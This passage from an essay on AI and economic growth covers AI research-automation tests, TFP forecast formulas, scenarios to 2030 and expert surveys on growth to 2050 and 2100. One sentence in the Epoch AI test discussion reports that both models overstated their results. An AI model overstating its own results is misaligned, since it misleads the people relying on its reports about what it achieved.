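AI research is a more relevant test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

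The result bears on whether a shortage of computing power will hold back AI research. Learning 2.3 times as much from each unit of computing is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips. If this efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would rise 16-fold in a year, far faster than the supply of chips. But there must be some limit to how much anyone can learn from one experiment, and eight tasks are a small sample.

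AI did much worse when Epoch AI tested whether it could invent something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

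These findings are consistent if AI is good at choosing experiments within a well-defined project but still poor at inventing important new methods. Suppose inventing methods takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't help with it. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would be at most ten times as fast. That is still a very large speedup, so weakness at one task doesn't rule out explosive progress. But AI doesn't yet do everything else instantly, and how quickly models learn to invent methods may matter more than further gains at tasks they already do well.

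### Why the evidence fits all three outcomes

Faster research in a few fields does little for the whole economy at first. If AI doubled the pace of research in fields that make up a tenth of all research, total research input would rise by 10% and TFP growth would rise from 1.3% to about 1.4% a year, but only after companies had put the new ideas to use.

What happens next depends on whether AI spreads to the other nine-tenths:

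- If AI stays limited to software and mathematics, the number of human researchers stops growing and ideas keep getting harder to find, growth fades towards stagnation.
- If AI takes over a few per cent of the remaining human research tasks each year, growth stays moderate.
- If AI learns to do most research and most physical work within a couple of decades, growth could become radical.

Stagnation, moderate growth and radical transformation could all begin with the figures we see now. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and the contribution doubles every year, reaching 0.4 points after two years and 12.8 points after seven. If the contribution instead stops rising after two years, growth stays moderate. The two paths are identical for the first two years, and even a gain of 0.4 points would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in annual productivity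 growth.

AI's share of research spending outside software would probably be a better early indicator than total output. The model behind the 13% threshold uses this share to measure automation. If drug companies, engineering firms and chip manufacturers began to spend a tenth of their research budgets on AI labour, that would be a stronger sign of wider acceleration than another mathematical proof.

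### One formula, two very different forecasts

With so little evidence in the data, forecasts depend heavily on assumptions. The estimates by Acemoglu (2024) and by Aghion and Bunel (2024) show this most clearly, because both use the same formula:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving per task × labour's share of costs

Aghion and Bunel's gain is about ten times as large as Acemoglu's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the numbers behind both, along with the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute, which use a similar approach:

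| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of them that AI is used for | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

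(Korinek and colleagues measure cost savings in logarithms, so multiplying their percentages gives slightly too low a total.)

Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most about three times as large as Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply. Nearly half of the gap comes from the share of tasks AI could affect. Changing only that input from 20% to 60% would raise Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.66% to 2%. His low figure reflects a judgement about what AI could do profitably within a decade. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his estimates of how many tasks AI could affect and how much it would save now look too cautious.

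Even the higher forecast adds little to growth when spread over a century. A TFP gain of 6.8% would raise income by about 12% once investment caught up, which is 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. The formula measures only the gain from automating one fixed set of tasks, so it leaves out faster research and any tasks that AI learns to do later.

### Scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a fuller model than the formula, in which companies also invest more and displaced workers look for new jobs. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) summarises the results for 2030:

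| Scenario | Share of all tasks AI is used for | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so the extreme case, in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, is not a forecast. Its model assumes the speed of AI progress rather than predicting it. The paper says that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario, but the model can't produce that kind of feedback. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

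Faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1% in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues found this surprising and call it a likely lower bound. The result makes sense over six years, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas accumulate slowly. It is weak evidence of the effect over several decades.

The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. Small effects so far could mean either that AI's impact will stay modest or that a much larger change is only beginning.

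Even the extreme scenario would not by itself count as radical transformation. If AI made the economy 32% larger within a decade and income otherwise grew 2% a year, growth would average about 4.9% over that decade. The acceleration would have to continue after 2030 for growth to average above 10% over a decade.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. With the median answers as inputs, the model projected growth close to the substantial scenario. This method is good for working out what people's beliefs about AI imply, but the respondents had no special knowledge of how quickly businesses will adopt it.

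### What experts expect by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most detailed survey of expert opinion. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow 2.5% a year, above the long-run official and private forecasts of about 1.7%. Some of that growth comes from a rising population, so the expected growth in income per person is somewhat lower.

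Participants also gave forecasts for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while matching their current cost and reliability. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% probability. Even in the rapid scenario, economists forecast GDP growth of only 3.5% by 2050.

If the economy grew 3.5% a year instead of 1.7% from 2030 to 2050, it would be about 42% larger at the end of that period. That is less than the 50% gain in the earlier calculation, which assumed infinitely productive cognitive work, σ at 0.5, and no movement of resources to other tasks. But the rapid scenario also includes robots that can work in almost any home or factory, which should remove many of the bottlenecks in that calculation.

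The economists' forecast therefore depends on slow adoption. They cited delays in businesses' use of AI, ageing populations, regulation, infrastructure shortages and the long history of steady growth. These are good reasons not to expect explosive growth, but 3.5% still seems low after twenty years with machines of this kind. The economists may have stayed too close to familiar growth rates. Their forecasts also varied much more when assuming rapid progress than for the future in general, so the median doesn't represent a consensus.

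### Few forecasts reach 2100

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects end within about 25 years. Acemoglu looks ahead ten years, as do Aghion and Bunel, and Moll and Imas limit their 4% to 5% baseline to the next 10 to 15 years. Jones and Tonetti's simulations continue to 2080 and beyond, but they show the consequences of assumptions rather than the most likely future.

Karger and colleagues describe two exceptions. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will make American GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075, adding less than 0.04 percentage points a year to long-run productivity growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI becomes able to replace human labour broadly. The forecasts differ so much mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much work AI will ever do.

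The older expert survey that Davidson cited, with its average growth forecast of 2.1% a year, also extended to 2100. It included no AI scenarios, so it can't show what respondents would have expected from AI that does research. Roodman's curve covers the whole century too, but it rests on the assumption that the old link between output and population still holds.

A forecast to 2050 covers only about a quarter of the next hundred years. Suppose income per person grows 2.5% a year until then. The century could still end in stagnation if growth averaged less than about 0.5% a year afterwards, or in radical transformation if it averaged more than about 4.5%.
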